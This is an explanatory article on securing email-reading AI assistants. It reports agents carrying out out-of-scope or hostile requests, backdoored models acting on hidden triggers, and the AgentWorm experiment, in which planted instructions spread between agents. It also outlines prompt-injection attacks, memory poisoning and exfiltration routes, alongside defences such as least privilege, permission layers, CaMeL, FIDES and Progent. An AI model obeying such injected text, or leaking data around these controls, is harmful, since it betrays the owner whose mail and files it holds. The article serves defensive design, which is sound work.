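The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. The true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). The result was for Anthropic's own software, so someone who builds an assistant on the same model may not get the same protection. Anthropic notes in its later card that browser attacks developed on an older model still work on newer ones when there are no additional safeguards.

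A buyer comparing products should therefore ask:

- Did the test use email, or at least tool calls?
- How many attempts did the attacker get, and could the attacker adapt?
- Which safeguards were on, and does this product include them?
- When did somebody last add new attacks to the test?

### Requests that the text can't settle

The figures don't show whether a good enough model could eventually recognise every attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this may be impossible for a fully autonomous assistant. Suppose someone emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The wording may not look suspicious. Whether the request is legitimate depends on whether the department head really approved it, and the assistant can't tell that from the email.

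Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory judges whether passing on information is appropriate by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it is shared. They apply the same five questions to an assistant's actions. An attacker can give any of these questions a false answer that would make the action appropriate if it were true.

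The formal version compares two situations. In one the request is genuine, and in the other an attacker has made it up. The assistant observes exactly the same thing, *o*, in both, including its memory and the results of any checks. Let π(*o*) be the probability that it acts. Then:

$$
\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{acts on the false request}}+\underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{refuses the genuine request}}=1
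$$

If the assistant never acts on the false request, it always refuses the genuine one. Any compromise between the two lowers one error rate by raising the other, and at least one of the rates is 50% or more.

The proof is very simple, so the disagreement is about how often such pairs of situations occur. An assistant that can look up the approval in the expenses system, or that asks its owner, observes something different in each situation. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to have proved that every deployment has such pairs, but they argue that any particular check covers only some of the claims an attacker could make, and that ambiguous cases will become more common as assistants work with less supervision.

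When no check is available, the sensible choice depends on what is at stake. If a fraction *q* of indistinguishable requests is false, acting costs less on average than refusing only when

$$
q\times\text{loss from a false request}<(1-q)\times\text{cost of refusing a genuine one}
$$

Suppose 1% of requests are false and refusing a genuine one costs the owner £5 of time. Acting on a request then makes sense if a mistake would cost less than £495. Confirming a meeting probably falls under that limit, while paying a large refund does not, even if the two emails look equally trustworthy.

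Better models and more context help a lot. On a sample of the business emails that claimed authorisation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly sent a reply 0.67% of the time, while Llama had done so in more than half of cases.

Assistants also carry out fewer out-of-scope requests when they have already handled legitimate ones. In another experiment, with 300 scenarios and no attacker, the owner delegated one kind of task and the assistant later received a request outside it. Without any history, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests. When it had first handled between one and ten legitimate requests, the figure fell to 7.0%. For GPT-5.4 it fell from 36.2% to 24.5%, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 32.2% to 24.2%. All three still carried out more than nine in ten of the legitimate requests, so they weren't simply refusing requests of every kind.

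In these cases the model had, or could infer, the information it needed, and a better model made better use of it. The theorem concerns cases where the information is missing. For example, an assistant can't learn what a department head said in a meeting by getting better at reading an email that doesn't mention it. More history can even hurt if a stranger has influenced it, as the memory attacks showed. Fixed defences have also generally done worse against attackers who adapt. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 0.67% to 96.7% when an automated attacker that knew the assistant's instructions could revise its emails.

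So the reply seems right about most everyday mistakes, but models still seem to need outside checks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Why triggers are harder to filter

All these figures are for attacks in which the email contains a request or a false claim. An email that triggers a weight backdoor needn't contain either, so there may be nothing for a classifier to flag. In Zhang and Pei's experiments, the trigger was an everyday word. Even if the owner knew the word, blocking it would also block every genuine email that contained it. When the trigger is a date, there may be no email to filter.

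Training a model to ignore instructions in emails doesn't address hidden triggers either. A backdoored model has learned to take the harmful action when the trigger appears, so it can act without treating a stranger's text as its owner's instructions.

A filter has one good chance to catch a stored rule, when the hostile text first arrives. Matsuoka examines several deployments and finds that neither filtering prompts nor scanning the model file blocks every route to a harmful action. A classifier that checks outgoing tool calls is more useful here, because the call may look suspicious even if the email didn't.

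### How much to rely on them

An owner should still want all four layers. Cleaning removes an easy way to hide instructions, classifiers catch familiar attacks and can warn the owner about them, and a well-trained model ignores most of what gets through. Choosing a model that obeys one hostile email in a thousand instead of one in twenty cuts expected incidents fiftyfold, with no extra work for the owner. The person who approves actions also sees fewer bad requests, and is then more likely to read each request.

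However, none of these layers reduces the damage when an attack succeeds. When deciding what the assistant may do, the owner should assume that a hostile email will eventually get through, or that the model already contains a rule no filter can detect. Filters are probably enough if the worst result is a mislabelled message. But if the assistant could send a tax return to a stranger, software outside the model must be able to block the tool call, or the design must keep the email's text away from the part of the assistant that can send.

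## Choosing what the assistant may read, change and send

A rule such as "never email strangers" limits the damage only if software outside the model enforces it, because a model whose hidden trigger has been activated can ignore its instructions. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents keep security guidance in text files, and that text the model reads later can override it. In all four agents they tested, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that handles incoming text.

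Matsuoka describes an experiment, AgentWorm, that compared written rules with enforced ones. Researchers sent OpenClaw agents messages that planted instructions in the agents' start-up files and then spread to other agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. A temporary sandbox, which kept the agent from changing its real start-up files, reduced the rate to zero.

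The permission layer is software that sits between the model and the tools and enforces permissions. It should hold the credentials, so that the model never receives them, and check every tool call before running it. The owner has to decide which calls it should block.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. Security engineers have used this principle since the 1970s, and it works well against hidden triggers because the owner doesn't have to know what the trigger is. For example, an email, date or stored note can't make the assistant delete mail if the assistant has no way to delete it.

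Products often request more access than they need. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the tools they offered. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations, although 32 would have been enough. Its permissions allowed it to change and delete mail, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's requested exactly the 32 it needed. The companies may have changed these permissions since, but anyone approving a product can make the same comparison on the screen where it requests access.

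*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels: which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the call contains, how much data comes back, and which permissions a helper agent inherits. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let a developer switch tools on or off but don't, by default, authorise each call. If the switch is the only control, an assistant that is allowed to email the accountant can also email anyone else.

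Permissions that look low-risk separately can also be more dangerous together. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of an agent that can combine data from email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to a secret may still be able to approve someone else's access to it. An agent that can read a mailbox has a similar power, because other services send password-reset links there.

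### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for a dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to leak a secret. Removing any one of them stops that attack.

Meta published a similar test, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) applies it by allowing an agent at most two of the following in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. Because the third item includes making changes, the test covers deletion, which the trifecta does not.

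| What the assistant can do | Trifecta | Rule of Two | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read strangers' mail and private files, and delete files, but contact nobody | Allows | Forbids | Lost files |
| Read public enquiries and order stock, with no private data | Allows | Allows | Unwanted purchases |
| Read only the owner's own documents and send mail | Allows | Allows | A leak triggered by a date |
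| Read the mailbox and add labels | Allows | Forbids | A mislabelled message |

Both tests are too loose to stop the purchases, which need no secret, or the leak triggered by a date, which needs no hostile email because a backdoor in the model's weights can supply the instruction. Taken literally, the Rule of Two is also too strict. It would stop the example assistant from applying labels or accepting a meeting, since reading the mailbox already exposes it to both secrets and strangers' text. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve exceptions one at a time.

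Tracking exposure only within one session is also a problem if the assistant keeps notes. Parkinson and colleagues still count a session as exposed after the agent loses access to a sensitive file, because the contents remain in the model's context, but they assume that the agent's memory disappears when the session ends. The example assistant's notes carry over to later sessions, so its owner should count any session that loads notes taken from strangers' mail as exposed to untrusted input.

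The Rule of Two is probably the better starting point for an email assistant. The owner should still ask what harm the assistant could do if it had no access to secrets, or if it never received a hostile email.

### What mail permissions allow

Google and Microsoft enforce mail permissions on their own servers, so these limits hold even if the assistant's software has a bug. But each permission covers a lot. Google offers these among its scopes for Gmail:

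| Gmail scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading messages and settings |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail |
| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending, but not deleting permanently without going through the trash |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Changing settings and filters |
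| `https://mail.google.com/` | Reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail |

Gmail's `gmail.compose` permission, which lets a program create drafts, also lets it send them, according to Google's reference page for sending a draft. An owner who wants a draft-only assistant therefore has to keep the credential in a tool server that lets the assistant create drafts but not send them. Google would still accept a request to send from any other program that obtained the credential.

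Microsoft separates permission to draft mail from permission to send it. According to an independent catalogue of Microsoft's permissions, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an app create, read, update and delete mail but "Does not include permission to send mail." A Microsoft product manager explains that *Mail.ReadWrite* includes everything *Mail.Read* can do. A Microsoft permission for drafting therefore also lets the assistant read and delete mail in the mailbox.

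Two other Microsoft permissions call for caution. `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite` lets an app change the contents of messages that aren't drafts, which an assistant that writes replies doesn't need to do. `Mail.Send`, when an administrator grants it to an application with its own token, lets that application send mail as any user, according to Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user*. For one person's assistant, a permission tied to that person's sign-in is much safer.

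If an assistant only needs to write drafts, Google's permission also lets it send email, while Microsoft's also lets it read and delete email. Neither permission is smaller than the other, so the owner has to judge which extra power would do more harm. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines whether a task has a single smallest set of permissions. Google lists the permissions, which it calls scopes, for every operation in 517 of its programming interfaces, but where several would do, it leaves the choice to the developer.

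### Going through the tools

For the example assistant, a reasonable set of decisions is:

| Power | Decision | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Narrow | Chosen folders, last 30 days, no security mail |
| Write drafts | Keep | The drafting tool cannot send |
| Send mail | Remove, or narrow | Recipients the owner has approved, a few messages an hour |
| Change filters and forwarding | Remove | |
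| Edit the calendar | Narrow | The owner's own entries, no outside guests |
| Read files | Narrow | One folder, read-only |
| Fetch web pages | Remove, or narrow | Approved sites only |
| Run commands | Remove | |

**Reading.** None of Google's scopes limits reading by folder, sender or age, so the tool server has to apply these limits before it returns search results. If mail has arrived at a steady rate for ten years, an assistant limited to the last 30 days can read less than 1% of it. It can still leak something, but far less. However, it can't look up what a client agreed to three years ago unless the owner gives it temporary access.

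A limit by sender mainly reduces the amount of hostile text the model reads. On unattended runs, the tool server could return full messages from known senders and only the sender and date for other messages. This protects less well than a limit by age, since attackers can forge a sender or take over a real account. A new client's enquiry would also wait until the owner looks at it.

Password-reset links and login codes need stricter treatment, because whoever reads one may be able to take over another account. A filter can remove many of these messages but will miss some. Registering important accounts under a separate email address that the assistant has no credentials for is more reliable. Changing those accounts may take an afternoon, and the owner then has a second mailbox to check.

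**Sending.** A tool server for Proton Mail can restrict an assistant to drafting mail and can restrict which recipients it sends to. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a middle setting in which the assistant can file, label and draft. In that setting, the assistant's tool list leaves out the five tools that send mail, so it has no sending tool to call.

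With every tool switched on, the server blocks mail to any address that has appeared only in a message body or attachment. This stops the assistant from forwarding mail to an address that a hostile email merely mentions. The owner can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't edit. Considus gives no attack-test results for these limits.

The server accepts addresses from message headers, so it would also accept the address of someone who sent a hostile email. A list of people the owner has chosen is therefore safer than a list of everyone who has written. The assistant must not be able to edit this list, including by adding contacts. An approved list would also block the false accountant's address in the earlier corrupted-memory example. It wouldn't stop a harmful message to a colleague, like the one used in the invoice fraud of October 2026.

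**Filters and forwarding rules** stay active after the conversation ends, so a single change could send out copies of future mail for months. Gmail's permission for filters is separate from those for reading and sending, so the owner can withhold it and set up filters by hand.

Calendar invitations and web requests can both carry information out, so the calendar tool should block invitations to outside guests and the web tool should open only approved sites. Matsuoka notes that the name lookup a computer makes to find a website can also leak information. The approved list therefore has to cover page requests, name lookups, and any remote images that load when the assistant's answer appears.

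The list should leave out sites where anyone can upload or post. Matsuoka writes that the agent in the OpenAI security test used paste sites and file drops, among other channels, and switched to another when one failed. An assistant that mostly answers mail probably needs very few websites, and the owner can use a separate assistant with no mailbox access for other research.

**The command line.** OpenClaw's command tool can create, edit or delete files wherever the computer or sandbox permits, and its sandbox is off by default, as Matsuoka notes. Commands could also restore powers the owner has removed elsewhere, such as using the network or editing memory. AgentWorm examined 82 public configurations and found none with the sandbox switched on. Any scripts the owner needs should run in a sandbox with no mailbox credential or network connection.

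**Short-lived credentials.** Microsoft recommends a permanent role with few permissions, plus extra access that expires automatically when the job is done. It warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. A thief has much less time to use a one-hour credential than a permanent one. But an hour is plenty of time to leak data, so expiry can't replace a limit on what the credential allows.

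**Rate and spending limits.** Suppose the permission layer starts with an allowance of *b* messages and adds *r* more each hour. Whatever the model does, it can't exceed

$$
\text{messages sent in }t\text{ hours}\le b+rt
$$

If the assistant starts with an allowance of five messages and gains one more each hour, it could send at most 13 in an eight-hour night. This limit would stop it from emailing everyone in the address book, though one message is enough to leak a tax return. The same kind of limit can apply to deletions. An assistant with a payment tool should also have a low spending cap set at the bank or shop, where the model can't change it.

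### Three configurations for the same assistant

The full-access configuration is the example assistant with all its original powers.

In the draft-only configuration, the assistant can read a month of mail and one folder of harmless files, write drafts, and edit the owner's own calendar entries. It can't access the web, run commands or send anything. The program that displays its answers doesn't load remote images.

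The assistant's work can be split between a reader and a sender. The reader has the same limited access to mail and can't send. The sender can't open the mailbox, and sends only standard messages, such as meeting confirmations, to approved people. The reader chooses the message, recipient and date from a fixed list and can't pass any free text to the sender. In Gmail, the reader could use `gmail.readonly` and the sender `gmail.send`.

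| | Full access | Draft only | Separate read and send roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*, access to a secret | Survives: the whole mailbox and the owner's files | Survives: a month of mail | Survives in the reader only |
| *T*, an activated trigger | Survives | Survives | Survives in both |
| *A*, authority to act | Survives | Reading and drafting survive; sending does not | Reader can read; sender can send standard messages |
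| *E*, an open outbound channel | Survives: mail, calendar, web and commands | Closed unless the owner sends a draft | Approved recipients only, with no free text |
| *R*, an adversary who receives the result | Survives | Survives, but needs the owner to send something | Needs control of an approved recipient's mailbox |
| Worst remaining action | Leaking or deleting everything within reach, or having someone pay a false invoice | A misleading summary or draft that the owner acts on | A false standard message to a known contact |
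| Convenience lost | None | No automatic replies, web research or searches of old mail | Automatic replies are limited to standard messages; more setup |

The draft-only assistant can't complete a leak by itself, but its owner could by sending a draft without reading it. The protection also depends on the email provider. With Gmail, only the tool server prevents the assistant from sending email. Microsoft's mail service itself blocks sending, but a fault in the tool server could let the assistant delete email.

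Separate reading and sending roles work only if the two parts run separately and neither can obtain the other's credential. If the reader could pass free text to the sender, the sender could include a secret in a message to an approved person or be influenced by a stranger's instruction. Parisel similarly treats a communication link between two agents as two-way, because even a returned result can influence the agent that receives it.

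Draft-only access is a sensible default for most people, particularly for unattended runs. Separate roles may be worth the work for someone who answers many routine requests. Full access is hard to justify for an unattended assistant that reads mail from strangers.

### Why removing authority closes every route

In the August 2026 paper behind the five leak conditions, Matsuoka also works out which controls would stop dormant rules from causing destruction across a large number of assistants. Let *C* stand for everything the attack needs on each assistant: a surviving rule, its trigger, authority to act, a target within reach and a failed recovery. The attack can reach many assistants in three ways:

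$$
\text{widespread destruction}=C\wedge\big[(R_I\wedge R_T)\vee(R_S\wedge R_T)\vee R_P\big]
$$

The symbol ∨ means "or". *R<sub>I</sub>* means that many people install the same poisoned model or add-on, *R<sub>S</sub>* means that clean assistants pick up a rule later, *R<sub>T</sub>* means that somebody sends the trigger to many assistants, and *R<sub>P</sub>* means that assistants infect one another.

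A cut set is a group of conditions whose removal makes the attack impossible. Each condition in *C* is a cut set by itself, so removing any one of them, such as the authority to act, closes every route. Scanning models removes only *R<sub>I</sub>*, so rules can still arrive later or spread between assistants. Blocking the ways in instead requires stopping either both *R<sub>T</sub>* and *R<sub>P</sub>*, or all three of *R<sub>I</sub>*, *R<sub>S</sub>* and *R<sub>P</sub>*.

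Matsuoka's proof is about widespread destruction, but the same logic applies to a leak from one mailbox:

$$
\text{leak}=S\wedge A\wedge E\wedge R\wedge(T_{\text{email}}\vee T_{\text{stored}}\vee T_{\text{weights}})
$$

Even a perfect filter for hostile instructions in email would remove only *T*<sub>email</sub>. A stored rule or a weight backdoor could still cause the leak. Removing the assistant's authority to send anything out would block the leak wherever the instruction came from.

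This works only if every action passes through the permission layer, so a single command tool left outside it can undo the protection. Blocking an action also doesn't remove the planted rule. In the AgentWorm experiment, some agents whose commands were blocked still kept and spread instructions they couldn't carry out. Those instructions could become harmful if somebody later gave the agents more permissions, so an owner should check the assistant's memory and settings before adding a tool.

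### Permissions that change with the task

A fixed set of permissions has to cover the most demanding task, so it is too broad for the others. An assistant that sometimes confirms meetings doesn't need permission to send email while it summarises the mail. Most mail services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a kind of action, such as sending mail, not the particular message the user asked for.

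**MiniScope** chooses the smallest set of existing permissions for each request. The model submits a plan, and ordinary software works out which permissions the plan needs. In outline, it solves

$$
\min_x\sum_p c_p x_p\quad\text{such that the granted permissions cover every operation in the plan}
$$

Here *x<sub>p</sub>* is 1 if the software grants permission *p* and 0 otherwise, and *c<sub>p</sub>* is a weight that rises with the number of operations the permission allows. The user can grant a missing permission once or permanently, as with app permissions on a phone. MiniScope then checks each call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

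Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the permissions. The commercial models found the smallest set 70% to 83% of the time, and the open models 20% to 34%. This is a good reason to leave the calculation to ordinary software. MiniScope's weakness is that its permissions are as broad as the mail service's own, so once the user allows sending, it doesn't limit whom the assistant can email.

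Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) can restrict who an agent sends email to because its rules cover the contents of each tool call. For example, it could apply this restriction when a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. A language model writes the first rule, which allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to Alice on the chat service Slack. The language model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. A logic-checking program recognises that these would expand the agent's powers, so they need approval.
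3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name. The new rule limits posts to her, and takes effect without approval because it only narrows what the agent can do.
4. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the current rules allow and *P′* is the proposed replacement, an update can take effect automatically only when

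$$
A(P')\subseteq A(P)
$$

A hostile email may mislead the model that writes the rules, but the agent can't gain new powers without approval.

*Authorization Architectures* argues that researchers should measure wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The published results cover these three measures unevenly.

| System | Security | Tasks and users |
|---|---|---|
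| MiniScope | Measured the size of permissions, not attack success | 1–6% slower; 18–60% confirmation rate in simulated Gmail use |
| Progent | Attack success on AgentDojo was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it; on ASB, 70.3% without and 3.9% with | Task success stayed about the same; 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval |
| PAuth, from *Beyond OAuth* | Blocked every hostile call on AgentDojo and in an OpenClaw deployment | Allowed every legitimate task |

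AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. AgentDojo's tasks include managing email and calendars. Progent's results are encouraging because they came from tests in which the simulated user approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. The main tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, but Progent also cut the attack success rate on the more resistant Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

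A simpler defence that removed whole tools before each task did worse than Progent on both security and task success. It could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it. For the example assistant, this suggests a limit on recipients is worth the extra work if the owner wants it to send mail.

PAuth builds its permissions from the wording of the request, and its perfect scores may not carry over to less clear requests. *Authorization Architectures* warns that a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for broader permission than the user intended. Progent doesn't prevent misleading summaries. Most of its failures on ASB involved harmful tools that closely resembled the ones the task needed.

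These tests don't cover backdoors in a model's weights. In Progent's main tests, the same model ran the agent and wrote the rules. If that model had a backdoor, it might also write rules that were too loose, so it is safer to have a different model write the rules and a person check the first set.

**Elastic Least Privilege**, the proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, would make extra access temporary and increasingly expensive. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by the owner. Each loan expires and uses up a budget that refills slowly. The cost rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

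$$
\text{cost multiplier}=\frac{1}{1-\phi}
$$

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, the multiplier is 1.5 when the session has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the software always blocks the third.

Parkinson and colleagues describe a simulated coding agent that reads a hostile instruction to publish private code. The agent borrows access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the software refuses both attempts to publish. They chose the numbers to illustrate the design, and nobody has yet measured how well it works. They note that a disclosure can take seconds, so the owner should forbid irreversible actions or approve each one rather than rely on a budget.

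The proposal depends on a model choosing less powerful tools when it can see the downsides of each one. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested part of this assumption on eight models. Each of 544 tasks could be done with any of three ordinary tools or three needlessly powerful ones, but the ordinary tools failed the first time. Showing the models how powerful each tool was reduced premature use of the powerful ones by up to 19.3 percentage points.

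In the best case, combining labels with an instruction to prefer less powerful tools raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. This would reduce accidents with little downside, but the model could ignore the labels, and a model following an activated rule probably would.

Task-specific permissions work best inside fixed limits. Progent applies a fixed policy first, and the rules for a particular task can't allow anything that policy forbids. The example assistant's fixed policy could always forbid commands, new filters and unapproved recipients. The rules for summarising the mail could also forbid sending altogether.

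## Keeping strangers' text away from the part that acts

A sender that accepts only choices from a fixed list can't handle an ordinary request such as "send Anna the address in Tom's email", because the message has to include some of Tom's words. Several newer designs can handle such requests by letting an email's contents fill in a value, while only the owner's request decides which actions the assistant takes.

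### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the owner's requests and can call tools, but never sees the text of an email. The quarantined model, or reader, sees emails but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and carries material between the two models. If the owner asks for a summary of the latest email:

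1. The planner asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores the text as `$VAR1`, and tells the planner only that name.
2. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the reader.
3. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that it is ready.
4. The planner asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the summary appears on the owner's screen.

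An email may contain an instruction to delete the mailbox, but the reader, the only model that sees the email, can't delete anything. The planner may receive the reader's answer directly only if the controller can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of five permitted categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets raw text reach the planner defeats it. The sender of a hostile email can also still manipulate the owner through the summary.

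Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in 2025. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The planner makes the right plan, but the reader takes the address from the notes. If an attacker has altered them, the assistant sends the document to the wrong person.

### CaMeL, step by step

The DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to close this gap. It turns the owner's request into a short program, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose Tom has emailed the address of a restaurant, and the owner wants Anna to have it. The program might be:

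```
anna    = find_contact("Anna")
email   = latest_email(sender="Tom")
address = ask_reader("Find the postal address", email)
send_email(recipient=anna, body=address)
```

The planner writes all four lines before anything opens Tom's email. CaMeL's interpreter then runs them and tags every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so the restaurant's address still counts as Tom's text after the reader has extracted it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

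| Part of the request | Who supplies it | What a sensible policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to send one email | The owner, through the planner | Nothing more |
| Anna's email address | The owner's contact list | A trusted source |
| The restaurant's address | Tom, through the reader | May be untrusted, but Anna must be allowed to read it |

Tom's email might also contain an instruction to forward the owner's invoices. The reader may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools and has seen only this email, and the program has no step that forwards invoices. At worst, the reader returns something other than the address, and Anna gets a strange message.

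If Tom's email gives a false address, Anna gets the false address. Every check passes because the assistant used Tom's text as the owner asked. A wrong restaurant address is a nuisance, but a false bank account number could cost Anna money.

If the owner instead asks the assistant to send a contract to the email address in Tom's message, the recipient's address comes from an untrusted source. The policy requires a trusted one, so the system refuses or asks the owner.

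This protection depends on someone having written the policy. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the correct plan, but an attacker's text in the message replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A policy that accepted only IDs from trusted sources would have blocked the attack, but also the owner's genuine request.

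### Information-flow control in FIDES

CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and restricts where labelled data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, Microsoft's version for agents. Each value has an integrity label, which records who could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the assistant combines two values *x* and *y*, the labels combine too:

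$$
\text{writers}(xy)=\text{writers}(x)\cup\text{writers}(y),\qquad
\text{readers}(xy)=\text{readers}(x)\cap\text{readers}(y)
$$

The simplest way to use these labels is to label the whole conversation. Once the model has read a stranger's email, the software treats everything it produces as untrusted and refuses any tool call with serious consequences. This is safe, but the assistant isn't much use if it can't act after reading mail.

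FIDES therefore hides part of what a tool returns. If a piece of the result is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts, such as a date the mail server added, stay visible. CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance, whereas the FIDES planner can read trusted results and choose one step at a time.

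For the message to Anna, the planner finds Tom's email with its body hidden, queries the reader for the address, and receives a second variable. It then calls the sending tool with Anna as the recipient and that variable as the body. FIDES can require that the recipient and the decision to send be trusted while allowing the body to be untrusted.

The confidentiality check is more awkward. Costa and colleagues suggest that an email's permitted readers could be its sender and recipients, here Tom and the owner. A strict policy would then require

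$$
\{\text{Anna}\}\subseteq\{\text{Tom},\ \text{owner}\}
$$

which is false, so FIDES would refuse the owner's own request. A looser policy checks only integrity. If no untrusted text influenced the decision to send, the software assumes the owner meant Anna to see the address. The looser policy is probably right for most of a personal mailbox, with the strict one for tax records and similar material.

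Sometimes the planner needs information from the hidden text to carry out a request, such as "if Tom proposes a meeting, put it in my calendar". FIDES lets the reader answer yes or no to whether Tom proposed one. A policy can accept that answer because one bit is too small to contain an instruction. The date and time then go to the calendar tool inside a variable.

### Mandatory access control on tools

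Mandatory access control limits what a program may do through system-wide rules that the program can't change. SELinux does this for Linux. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent applies the same idea to an agent's tools, without a second model or a program written in advance.

The developer labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are personal. While the agent works, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between tools, agents and databases. Each rule specifies a path through the graph and whether to deny the call, ask the user or allow it. One rule denies sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered material from outside. Another denies sending email after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

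For Anna's message, the path runs from the mail-reading tool through the agent to the sending tool. If the developer has labelled incoming mail as unfiltered outside material and sending as sensitive, SEAgent blocks the message. It would do this even if Tom's email were honest, because the rule depends on the path, not on which words pass along it. The owner could change the rule to require the owner's approval instead, or add a condition on the recipient. A false restaurant address would still get through if the owner approved the message.

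SEAgent is probably easier to add to an existing assistant than CaMeL or FIDES, but it is less precise in separating good requests from bad ones. It also allows any call that matches no rule, so a forgotten label or rule could let a harmful call through.

### CaMeL's successors in 2026

**Checking the plan in advance.** *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the whole program before any tool runs. The software turns the program into a diagram of every path it could take, then tests each path against rules such as "never send to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks a rule, the software describes that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program. For the contract request, this check could reject the plan before anything opened Tom's email. The method simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

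Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases where CaMeL's interpreter loses track of a value's source and treats untrusted data as trusted. They designed a small programming language that prevents this and gave a computer-checked proof that it does. Their agent, Randori, first practises on simulated tools, where it can correct its mistakes safely. Its planner can also endorse an untrusted value, declaring in advance that the program may use it as if it were trusted.

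*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants made of several agents, each protected by CaMeL. In one test, a user asked the assistant to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A coordinating agent got the records from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents handled it as data, but the messaging agent's planner read it as part of its user's request, so the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

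The proposed fix, Multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data. Its interpreter rejects any instruction built from a tool's results. An email assistant split into a reader and a sender needs the same separation if free text has to pass between them.

### What the tests found

Most of these systems have results on AgentDojo or on variants of it.

| System | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
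|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | 152 with an ordinary agent, none with FIDES and its policies | Email, calendar and file tasks: 75% with an ordinary agent, 59% with FIDES |
| SEAgent | 39.1% without it, 0% with it | On another benchmark: 73.0% without it, 68.3% with it |
| CaMeL, rerun by Garby and colleagues with GPT-5.2 | None with policies on | Banking tasks: 66.7% with policies off, 37.5% with them on |
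| Randori | 2 of 1,296 runs, across three models | Banking tasks: 75% with GPT-5.2 |
| Multi-CaMeL, average of five models | 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL | On industrial tasks: about 25 percentage points lower than without CaMeL |

These designs get excellent security results on AgentDojo, but the benchmark overstates their security. Garby and colleagues sorted its 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that no sensible plan for the task would contain, so planning before reading strangers' text was generally enough to defeat it. Only the other 47 really tested the labels and policies.

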